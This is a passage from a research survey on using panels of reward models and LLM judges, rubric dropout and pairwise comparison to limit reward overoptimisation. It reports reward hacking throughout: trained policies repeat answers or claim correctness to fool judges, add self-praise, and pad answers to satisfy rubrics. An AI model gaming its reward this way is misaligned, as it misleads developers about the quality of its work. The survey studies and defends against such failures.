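This setup favors panels, though, because the gold judge supplied the labels. Their only errors were the random flips, so there was no consistent mistake for all five judges to learn. Labels from people can contain such mistakes.

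Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human labels in *Helping or Herding?* and also tested whether a new seed makes a judge different enough from the others. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in the seed, which also determined the sample of text each model saw. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times per task, producing 25 reward models for every task and size. This let them compare panels whose members shared one pretrained model with panels whose members each came from a different one.

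The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary data. At the largest size, their accuracy on pairs of Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when used to pick the best of 16 answers, two reward models with different pretraining picked different answers more than half the time. The answer that a reward model scored highest also got higher scores from models that shared its pretraining than from those that didn't, which suggests that shared pretraining leads to shared errors.

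Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model to check the selected answers. The summary selected by a single 3-billion-parameter judge beat the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time. A panel of judges with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and a panel of separately pretrained judges raised it to 90%. Both panels averaged their judges' scores, which was usually the best or nearly the best way to combine them. Taking the lowest score did worse overall, although on this task, with the smaller judges, cautious rules did slightly better than averaging.

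The larger reward model was trained on the same human labels as the panel, so it might have shared some of the panel's mistakes. PaLM-2, a general language model not trained on those labels, also preferred the panels' choices to a single judge's, both for summaries and for an assistant's replies. For the replies, its preferences did not differ significantly between the two kinds of panel.

Rules such as taking the lowest score can also be distorted when the judges are reward models trained on pairs of answers, because that training determines only the difference between the two scores. Suppose one judge scores two answers 1 and 0, and another scores them 6 and 5. The judges agree on the difference, but the lowest score always comes from the first judge, so the second has no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty in training that pulls the two scores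 in each pair toward a sum of zero.

The judges in both studies were near-copies of one another. In 2026, Afrin and Shihab tested a more varied set of five reward models, three based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. A SmolLM2 model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school math questions, and an exact answer check gave the gold score. Afrin and Shihab tried all 31 possible panels, from single judges to the full five. Comparing just one panel with one judge would have confused the effect of panel size with the quality of the particular judges.

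They reserved 120 of the questions for the final test. On 44 of these, at least one of the 32 answers was correct. The table shows how often each method chose a correct answer. The single judge is the one that did best on separate questions, and CARE, described earlier, is meant to separate quality from shared biases.

| Method | Correct answers chosen (of 120) |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
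| CARE | 11 |
| Mean of five | 12 |
| Lowest of five | 13 |
| Mean less a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights that account for correlated errors | 13 |

The best rules beat the plain mean by one question, which is well within chance. The panel's advantage over a single judge was also small but somewhat clearer. The panel chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the five single judges did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also overrated its winners much less than they did, a difference of 0.107 on the judges' common scale (interval 0.080 to 0.139).

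Choosing the best judge in advance hardly helped. That judge picked 9 correct answers, about as many as an average single judge, so the panel was the safer option here even for a developer with some labeled data. But the panel still failed to pick a correct answer on 32 of the 44 questions that had one. The SmolLM2 model answered only about 3% of the questions correctly, so these comparisons rest on very few correct answers, all from one task.

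The judges weren't independent, even though they came from three different families. In an earlier test with another reward model as the gold judge, Afrin and Shihab estimated that four of these judges, from all three families, were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

### Training against a panel of near-copies

In reinforcement learning, the policy can move toward answers that every judge overrates. Coste and colleagues trained their policy for 3,000 steps with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Without a KL penalty, taking the lowest score or penalizing variance reduced the fall in the gold score but didn't prevent it. With a small KL penalty of 0.01, both rules prevented the fall without a notable loss in quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which restricted the policy so much that it lowered the final gold score.

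The judges' disagreement during training helps explain why the cautious rules worked. With noisy labels, the variance between the judges grew to about 2.5 times its initial value when the policy trained on their mean. It grew by only about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had apparently found answers that some judges greatly overrated, and the penalty steered the other policy away from such answers.

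Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results. During their reinforcement learning runs, the larger reward model's score often fell while the training reward kept rising. This happened most with single judges, but also in many cases with panels whose judges shared the same pretraining. With panels of separately pretrained judges, it happened only at the smallest size. PaLM-2's scores showed more of these declines than the larger reward model's did, so the larger reward model, a gold judge trained on the same labels as the panel, had understated the exploitation.

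### Habits that every judge rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the policy's writing that the panel had failed to prevent. They found five, and every judge on the panel scored each change as an improvement.

After training with the panel, about half of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much from the post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training exaggerated these preferences. On the third task, where the reward measured whether a news summary agreed with its article, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, so they made fewer specific claims that could be wrong.

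The habit of writing very short summaries may also explain why panels helped little on the third task and why separate pretraining made almost no difference there. Such summaries are an easy way to score well on factual accuracy, and any judge of it is likely to reward them.

A penalty for disagreement doesn't catch these habits. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members of a panel disagree usefully about borderline cases similar to their training data, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on answers far from it. That would be extremal Goodhart in every judge. Monteiro Paes and colleagues see the panel's failure as an example of what their theorem predicts when judges share a bias.

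Two designs need less compute but give up even more diversity. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, gave a single language model three output layers and used the lowest of the three scores. In PPO training, this matched the gold score reached with three separate reward models while using less memory and training time. Ramé and colleagues averaged the weights of several reward models into one, so scoring an answer takes no more compute than with a single judge. The reward models in both designs share their pretraining, so neither design is likely to remove errors that come from it.

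### A panel of different models as the reward

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, against judges from different developers. The task was again grade-school math. A judge read the problem and the solution and answered "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to "Yes". In the basic version, the policy judged its own answers, so the judge changed along with the policy.

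At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when an exact answer check supplied the reward. But when Rentschler and Roberts continued training far past that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The policy had begun to repeat its final answer many times, or to declare that the only logical conclusion was that the answer was correct. They attribute this to acquiescence bias, a tendency to answer "yes" whatever the question.

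They then added three judges whose weights stayed fixed: Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward was the mean of the four log-probabilities. It rose more smoothly than before, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising. The policy again found empty phrases, and this time most judges accepted them.

This result is more striking because the reward averages the logarithms of the judges' probabilities, which penalizes a single low score more than averaging the probabilities would. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary mean is 0.68, but the mean of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of only 0.29. The reward could therefore keep rising only if each of the four judges rarely gave the exploit a very low score.

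This was still a weak panel. All four judges were small or medium-sized base models, without the training that makes a model follow instructions well. One was the policy itself, and SmolLM3 had already proved exploitable as the only judge in an earlier run. The experiment shows that judges from four developers can share an exploitable flaw, but leaves open how long a panel of much stronger judges would resist exploitation.

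A small amount of outside evidence helped much more. Accuracy stayed stable when Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the true answers to 10% of the training questions, and it declined only slightly when they showed it 1%.

Surprisingly, 1% was nearly enough, and the logarithm may again be part of the reason. Suppose an empty phrase raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.95 on an ordinary question. The reward rises by only about 0.05. If the judge has the true answer and assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.001 for a wrong one, the reward is −6.9, a loss more than 100 times as large as that gain. Rentschler and Roberts's version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a few such questions could outweigh many ordinary ones. They didn't test this explanation.

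Changing the question put to the judge can also change what the policy learns. In another experiment, the policy saw the true answer to each problem during training and a random wrong answer during testing. Policies rewarded for correct answers learned to justify whatever answer they saw, whether the reward came from an exact check or from the judge. When the judge instead scored whether the solution followed logically from the problem, the policy mostly ignored the wrong answers and solved over 80% of the test problems.

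### A panel as the check on a single judge

Strong judges are expensive to run on every training answer, so a developer might train with one cheap judge and use a strong panel only to check the results. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Scale AI tried this on medical and science questions, with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on rubric scores from either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). On the starting policy's answers to medical questions, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and the strong judge on 92.1%.

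Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge accepted for the first time since the last check. They measured exploitation as the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. This share probably understates the exploitation, because a criterion isn't counted if even one panel member accepts it.

| Training judge | Subject | New credit that the whole panel rejected |
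|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of what the policy learned late in training was therefore how to satisfy criteria according to that judge alone. Medical policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. It also appeared on the external benchmark HealthBench, where the score of the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the score of the one trained with the strong judge rose until the end.

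The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer never stated. In the other 29%, the answer covered the right topic but not the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was almost the same for both.

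This similarity is a bad sign for panels that grade with rubrics, because it suggests that very different models find the same kinds of criteria hard. But the models may still fail on different answers, in which case requiring unanimity would remove many of these errors from the reward. The study used its panel only to check the results, so it doesn't show whether requiring unanimity would help.

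The researchers also found a way to detect the problem without a panel. They have the policy write ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. If training works, this gap shrinks, because the policy learns to write such answers without seeing it. In all four runs, the measure's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and its best value came within 100 steps of the panel's. The weak judge's own score rose almost to the end, so it could not be used to decide when to stop.

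### Failures of the rubric itself

Better judges don't help when the rubric leaves out something important. The full panel of three models compared the untrained model's answers with those of the medical policy trained using the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without it.

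On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. In a sample of the rubrics, criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

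A long answer that mentions every relevant drug will score well on such a rubric even if some of the doses are wrong. As with the reward for copied sentences, a panel doesn't fix this, because every judge uses the same rubric.

The judgments without a rubric also came from language models and could be wrong. Length bias probably doesn't explain their preference for shorter answers, because model judges usually favor longer ones. But the instructions asked them to rate conciseness, which may have made them stricter about length. The loss of factual correctness is harder to explain by that instruction, and incorrect claims also increased during training in a separate count of factual claims.

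Training with the strong judge instead of the weak one cut the loss of overall quality by more than half, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. So the weak judge's errors caused part of the damage, and the rest remained when a much better judge applied the same rubrics.

### One known bias at a time

Real judges have many biases, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a reward with a single known flaw. One judge scored the answer against the rubric. A second checked for one irrelevant feature and added a bonus of 0.5 if it was present. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed format.

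They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (health questions). The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations. It never learned to use blessings on VerInstruct or the fixed format on HealthBench, perhaps because it rarely wrote them there by chance.

The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

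| Dataset | Feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | step 301 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | step 116 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | step 91 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | step 68 |

On both datasets, the policy took longer to exploit features that were less common in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the honest part of the reward makes a feature more common if good answers already tend to contain it. Self-praise took the longest to appear but did the most damage. On HealthBench's own test, the policy scored 36.1 after training with the self-praise bias, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without bias.

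Wang and colleagues varied the size of the bonus, which gives some idea of what averaging would do, although they didn't test a panel. If only one of three judges has a bias, averaging their scores shrinks the bias to a third. When Wang and colleagues cut the bonus from 1.0 to 0.3, a slightly larger reduction, exploitation spread no more slowly once it had begun. On VerInstruct, the fixed format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% prevalence regardless of the bonus.

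GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain this. If the answers in a group are equally good and half of them contain the feature, those with it get an advantage of +1 and those without it get −1, whether the bonus is 1.0 or 0.3. Shrinking the bonus weakens its effect only when the answers also differ in quality. Averaging a biased judge with two unbiased ones might therefore delay exploitation without preventing it. Under the lowest-score rule, the two unbiased judges would cancel the bonus completely.

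### Varying the criteria instead of the judges

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept a single cheap judge and changed which criteria counted toward the reward. At each training step, their method ignores a random 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria and computes the reward from the rest. It uses the same criteria for all answers to a prompt because GRPO compares those answers with one another. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

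Dropping criteria is meant to make shortcuts less dependable. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and the policy has learned a stock layout that always satisfies "well organized". The layout normally earns 0.1. If the method drops half the criteria, the layout earns 0.2 when that criterion remains and nothing when it doesn't, so the average reward is still 0.1.

The difference comes from GRPO. If two answers differ only in layout, the better-organized one gets its full advantage half the time and none the other half, so dropout halves the average push toward that layout. An answer that is better on many criteria keeps most of its advantage whichever criteria are dropped. Yang and colleagues offer a similar explanation as intuition, but say they haven't established that this is the mechanism.

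They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes for 600 steps, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. The gold judge graded answers to new questions from HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. With ordinary rubric training, the largest model's medical score from the gold judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

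The table gives the average gold score over steps 400 to 600, when exploitation was well under way.

| Model | Benchmark | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
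| 1.7 billion | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons and made no difference in the other, but it only slowed the decline. By step 600, the largest model's science score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Peak scores were similar with and without dropout, so a developer who could recognize the peak and stop there would gain little from it. Dropout is mainly useful to developers who can't afford a gold judge to detect the peak.

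Rubrics often contain similar criteria, and a shortcut can still work if the method drops one of them but keeps the other. With a dropout rate of 50%, it drops both of two similar criteria only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, which raises that chance to 50%. Yang and colleagues report that it improved the gold score further.

Dropout can't add missing criteria, so if a rubric never penalizes false claims, no random subset of it will either. The gold scores here may not fully reveal such failures, since HealthBench's own rubrics also give about three-quarters of their weight to things an answer should include.

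### What each kind of diversity gained

These studies varied different things, and the table lists them roughly in order of how different the sources of the reward were.

| What differed | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | Coste and colleagues | Up to 30% higher gold score in best-of-n, 75% with noisy labels; in training, needed a small KL penalty to stop the decline |
| Fine-tuning seed | Eisenstein and colleagues | Win rate of 87.3%, against 85.3% for one judge |
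| Pretraining seed | Eisenstein and colleagues | Win rate of 90%; fewer declines in training, but the same bad habits |
| Model family | Afrin and Shihab | 2.8 points more correct choices from 32 candidates; much less overrating |
| Model family | Rentschler and Roberts | Smoother reward, same late collapse |
| Criteria | Yang and colleagues | Late gold score 0 to 7 points higher; slower decline |
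| Kind of evidence | Rentschler and Roberts | True answers on 1% of questions nearly prevented the collapse |

None of these studies built the cheapest kind of panel, which would use one model with several differently worded prompts. Kohli's measurements on fixed answers suggest that such a panel would gain little, since rewording the prompt barely changed the effective number of judges. Asking a different question is more promising. When Rentschler and Roberts asked the same judge about a solution's logic instead of its answer, the policy learned different behavior.

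We can't tell from these results which kind of diversity helps most, because the tasks, models and amounts of optimization all differed. Using judges from different model families helped modestly when choosing among 32 answers but didn't prevent collapse in very long training, and the amount of optimization alone could explain the difference. The cleanest comparisons are within a single study. Eisenstein and colleagues changed only the pretraining and got a clear improvement. Rentschler and Roberts found that three extra judges didn't prevent the collapse, but a few true answers almost did.

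That remedy requires questions with known answers, and developers mostly use model judges for questions that have none. For an essay or medical advice, the closest equivalent would be a small set of expert grades, or a judge that can check individual claims against sources. None of these experiments tested whether 1% of such evidence would be enough. Nor did any of them train a policy against a panel as strong as the one Scale AI's researchers used as a check.

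## Comparison experiments: scoring an output against the alternative it replaces

In most of the experiments so far, the judge graded each output on its own. These grades tend to bunch together, so an acceptable answer can get the same grade as an excellent one. Suppose a policy writes four answers to the question about the Moon, and the judge gives each 8 out of 10. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which is also 8, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Best-of-n selection has to pick one of the four at random.

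Now suppose the judge instead compares each answer ten times with a baseline, an older model's answer. The four answers win 8, 6, 5 and 3 of their ten comparisons. The mean win rate is 0.55, and the advantages are about +1.4, +0.3, −0.3 and −1.4. Training can again favor some answers over others, but whether it favors the right ones depends on what the judge based its choices on.

### Subtracting a baseline

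The simplest comparative score is

gain = score(output) − score(baseline)

where the baseline is the output the developer would otherwise use. The idea has precedents in research on teams of learning agents, where a single score for the whole team reveals little about any one member. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer's difference rewards give each agent the team's score minus the score the team would have had without that agent. If ten robots collect 50 boxes and nine of them would have collected 48, the tenth robot's reward is 2. Foerster and colleagues later used a counterfactual baseline that keeps the other agents' actions fixed and averages over the actions this agent might have taken. GRPO's group mean plays a similar role, since it estimates the score of a typical answer from the policy.

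GRPO already subtracts the group's mean grade, so also subtracting a fixed baseline's grade doesn't change the advantages. If four outputs all score 8 and the baseline scores 6, each output has a gain of 2 and the advantages are still zero. The order of the candidates in best-of-n doesn't change either. The subtraction does matter when a developer is deciding whether to replace the baseline, because a grade of 8 is no reason to switch if the existing answer also deserves 8.

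For that decision, subtraction also removes some of the judge's errors:

measured gain = true gain + error(output) − error(baseline)

If the judge overrates every answer to a prompt by the same amount, subtracting the baseline's score from the output's score removes that error. But the subtraction also brings in the baseline's error. If the errors in the two scores each have variance σ² and correlation r, the measured gain has an error variance of 2σ²(1 − r), which is smaller than the σ² of a single grade only if r is above one half.

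In selection and training, comparing two texts can help only if the judge detects differences that don't show up in the grades it gives each text separately.

### Choosing among similar answers

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested whether judges notice more. GPT-5 graded four answers by Llama models to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. The dataset supplied a reference score for each answer.

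GPT-5's grades correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the variance in both sets of scores (74% for the judge and 81% for the references) came from differences between prompts. A judge can reach a respectable overall correlation by recognizing which prompts tend to get poor answers, but this doesn't help it choose among answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different grades, and gave both answers the same grade in 67% of pairs.

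Landesberg measured the effect of this as recovery, the share of the possible gain over a random pick that the judge achieves. If four answers deserve 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, perfect selection gets 0.90 and a random pick averages 0.74. A judge whose picks average 0.78 recovers about a quarter of the gain. Landesberg found that GPT-5 recovered 21.0%.

Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of answers directly. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery on these pairs rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where the separate grades had tied but the reference scores differed, the direct comparison picked the better answer 78.5% of the time. So GPT-5 could often tell the answers apart, even though its grades were too coarse to show it.

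That result needs some qualification, because choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. When Landesberg compared all four answers with one another and accounted for the tokens used, pairwise judging did worse than grading each answer separately, both with GPT-4.1-mini and in a pilot with GPT-5. The reference scores are also only a proxy for quality.

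The choice of judge also mattered a great deal. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 recovered 69.4% of the gain when grading four answers separately, while Llama-3.3-70B recovered 18.6%. A developer comparing judges should test them on answers of similar quality. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad answers to the main test, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, even though it was no better at telling the similar answers apart.

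### Why errors about the best answers do the most harm

Coarse grades are a particular problem at the top of the scale. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analyzed the same ideal policy as the theorem on growing panels, which multiplies each answer's probability by e^(score/λ). They express both true quality and the judge's score as percentiles of the starting model's answers, from 0 to 1. Let q(u) be the true percentile of the answer that the judge places at percentile u. The policy's average quality is then

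∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/λ) du / (λ(e^(1/λ) − 1))

The exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring answers, so mistakes about them dominate the result. The KL divergence, by contrast, depends only on λ.

The table applies this formula to two judges that each rank half of the answers in exactly the reverse order. The percentages are the average share of the starting model's answers that the policy's output beats.

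| λ | KL divergence | Perfect judge | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 58% | 57% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 99% | 99% | 51% |

Under light optimization, the two faulty judges look almost the same. Under strong optimization, the judge that confuses bad answers with terrible ones does no measurable harm, while the one that confuses good answers with excellent ones produces the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues observed. A judge that gives every answer in the better half the same grade would do less damage, because the policy's average would level off near 75%.

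Zhang and colleagues used this result to write better rubrics. GPT-4.1 first wrote a rubric from the prompt alone. It then read two answers and added or refined criteria to capture what distinguished them. The answers came from a good model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), a great one (Gemini 2.5 Pro), or a varied group of strong models. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each rubric with GRPO and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family.

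| Answers used to refine the rubric | General win rate | Health win rate | Finance win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four great, varied pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, so some of the gain may reflect its own biases. But the score on HealthBench, whose rubrics come from experts, also rose from 0.300 to 0.351. Zhang and colleagues report that the refined rubrics also reduced overoptimization in longer runs. In this design, the comparison takes place before training starts, and the judge still grades each output alone.

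### The untrained model's answer as the baseline

A developer who compares outputs during training must choose what to compare them with. The most literal alternative is the answer the model would have given without the training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) used this comparison in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* to keep a reward for accuracy from making the answers worse in other ways.

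Chen and colleagues' basic reward was F/(T + 1), where T is the number of factual claims in an answer and F is the number that web searches support. A model can raise this score by adding facts that don't answer the question. When asked who Leon Wildes is, an early version replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues therefore added 0.1 to the reward whenever a judge preferred the answer to one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they were training, as it was before this training. That same original model was also the judge.

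Training without the comparison raised the share of supported claims from 45.0% to 69.7%, but GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's only 43.5% of the time. With the comparison, this win rate was 54.4%, and the share of supported claims was almost as high, at 68.1%. Adding a bonus for the number of supported facts, without the comparison, lowered the win rate to 36.9%. The comparison didn't fully protect against a large bonus of this kind, as the win rate with both was still only 45.7%.

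A fixed baseline like this can become too weak to help as the policy improves. Suppose the policy writes four answers per prompt, as in this experiment, and each has the same independent chance of beating the baseline. The comparison gives no signal when all four win or all four lose. This happens for 12.5% of prompts when the chance of winning is 50%, but for 81% when it is 95%. Chen and colleagues' policy won only 54.4% of the time, so its baseline was still useful, but a developer training for much longer would need to replace the baseline with a newer answer. A baseline that is much too strong causes the same problem, because if each answer has only a 5% chance of winning, all four usually lose.

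Weak baselines also hide differences between finished systems. Suppose one system beats the baseline 95% of the time and another 98%. Their odds against the baseline are 19 to 1 and 49 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard way to turn win rates into strengths, the second system would beat the first in 72% of direct comparisons, although their win rates against the baseline differ by only three points.

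### A strong answer as the reference

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on everyday chat requests with different rewards. One reward was a grade from 1 to 10. Another was 1 if the judge preferred the answer to one by GPT-4o, and 0 otherwise. A third was a grade from 1 to 10 based on a rubric written for the prompt. The table shows the average score on a set of chat and writing benchmarks.

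| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.3 | 54.0 |
| Grade from 1 to 10 | 35.8 | 63.0 |
| Win over GPT-4o's answer | 39.9 | 67.0 |
| Grade with a rubric | 40.1 | 67.1 |

Comparison beat plain grading by about four points with both models, but grading with a rubric and no comparison did just as well. However, plain grading did slightly better than comparison on creative writing and on the older version of the Arena-Hard benchmark. Plain grading seems to have lacked something specific to measure the answer against, which either a rival answer or a list of criteria can provide.

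Judges can also use a strong answer as a reference when they compare two others. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 small and medium-sized models choose between two answers while seeing a third, written by GPT-4o. On five datasets with human labels, the judges' average accuracy was 79.1%, compared with 73.7% under the researchers' own prompt without a reference and 72.3% under an older one. Adding the reference to the older prompt raised accuracy only to 74.0%. Most of the benefit came from telling the judges how to use the reference, for example to check facts against it and to discourage material that goes beyond it.

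With a reference, average agreement between pairs of judges rose from 76.6% to 81.4%. More accurate judges agree more often, so this rise doesn't show that reading the same text made their errors more alike. If all the judges were equally accurate, these figures would imply that their errors correlate at roughly 0.4 both with and without the reference, close to what Kohli measured. By this rough estimate, the reference made each judge more accurate but did not make the panel more independent. As with a rubric, though, a mistake in the reference would affect every judge that uses it.

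Shi and colleagues then let two models judge their own answers in training. When the models judged with references, they scored on average 5.3 points higher on AlpacaEval and 3.6 points higher on Arena-Hard than when they judged without them.

### Other answers from the same group

Comparing each answer with the others in its GRPO group avoids an outdated baseline, because the opponents improve along with the policy. The reward is the share of these comparisons that the answer wins. The average win rate in a group is always one half, though, so the reward can't show whether the policy is getting better or worse. If every answer in the group has the same flaw, none of them loses points for it.

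*Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared this reward with others in training. The table gives scores on Arena-Hard, where both models started at 49.0.

| Reward | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Grade from 1 to 10 | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| Rank in the whole group | 49.7 | 50.8 |
| Win rate within the group | 51.4 | 51.8 |
| Win rate after removing cycles | 52.7 | 52.3 |

Comparison again produced higher scores than grading, but the differences are small, and each figure is the highest score from any training step in two runs. The two models were also trained with different algorithms, so the columns aren't comparable.

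The last row covers cycles, in which a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Grading each answer separately can't produce them. Liu and colleagues tested several judges on sets of four answers from RewardBench 2 and found cycles in 4.9% of the sets on average, and 6.7% for the worst judge. A judge that flipped a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in 62.5% of such sets, so these judges were mostly consistent. More accurate prompts tended to produce more cycles, perhaps because they led the judge to declare fewer ties, but this pattern rests on only four prompts.

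Their remedy deletes the fewest verdicts needed to remove all cycles, then scores each answer by its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. A, B and C then have equal raw win rates. Deleting the verdict for C over A ranks them A, B, C, but deleting either of the other two verdicts would also break the cycle and give a different order. The method therefore creates a ranking here that the judge's verdicts don't support. In a separate test, breaking cycles at random gained 0.4 points over raw win rates, and the full method gained 1.5. Because cycles were rare, some of the gain may be chance.

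Cycles distort rankings more on leaderboards that compare every system with one fixed baseline, as AlpacaEval does with GPT-4 Turbo. If system A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then with C as the baseline, B ranks above A even though A wins their direct comparisons. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that rankings were highly sensitive to the choice of baseline for this reason, and that the judge's bias toward one position in the prompt contributed to the cycles. It proposes a round-robin tournament that compares every system with every other, which takes many more calls to the judge.

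When a single baseline always comes first, a judge that favors the first text puts every new answer at the same disadvantage. Much of this bias cancels within a GRPO group, but it lowers all the win rates and can make a reasonable baseline behave like one that is too strong. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders.

### When style decides the comparison

A judge that must choose between two equally good answers has to base its choice on something other than quality. To study such choices, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025, *Pairwise or Pointwise?*) recorded which of two chatbot answers each of four judges preferred. They then had a language model rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style without changing its content. Under pairwise judging, the preference flipped in about 35% of cases. When the judges graded the answers separately,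 the order of the grades flipped in only 9%.

In another test, the two answers followed a set of formatting instructions equally well, which a program could confirm. Judges that graded each answer separately gave equal grades in 85% to 93% of cases, but judges that compared the two answers directly declared a tie in only 2% to 7%.

Coarse grades may be hard to flip simply because they are coarse, and Landesberg treated the same lack of sensitivity as a failure. But Tripathi and colleagues also compared an answer that followed all the instructions with an assertively worded one that broke some of them. Pairwise judges often chose the assertive answer, particularly when it broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of separate grades barely changed, so here grading captured the real difference despite the assertive wording.

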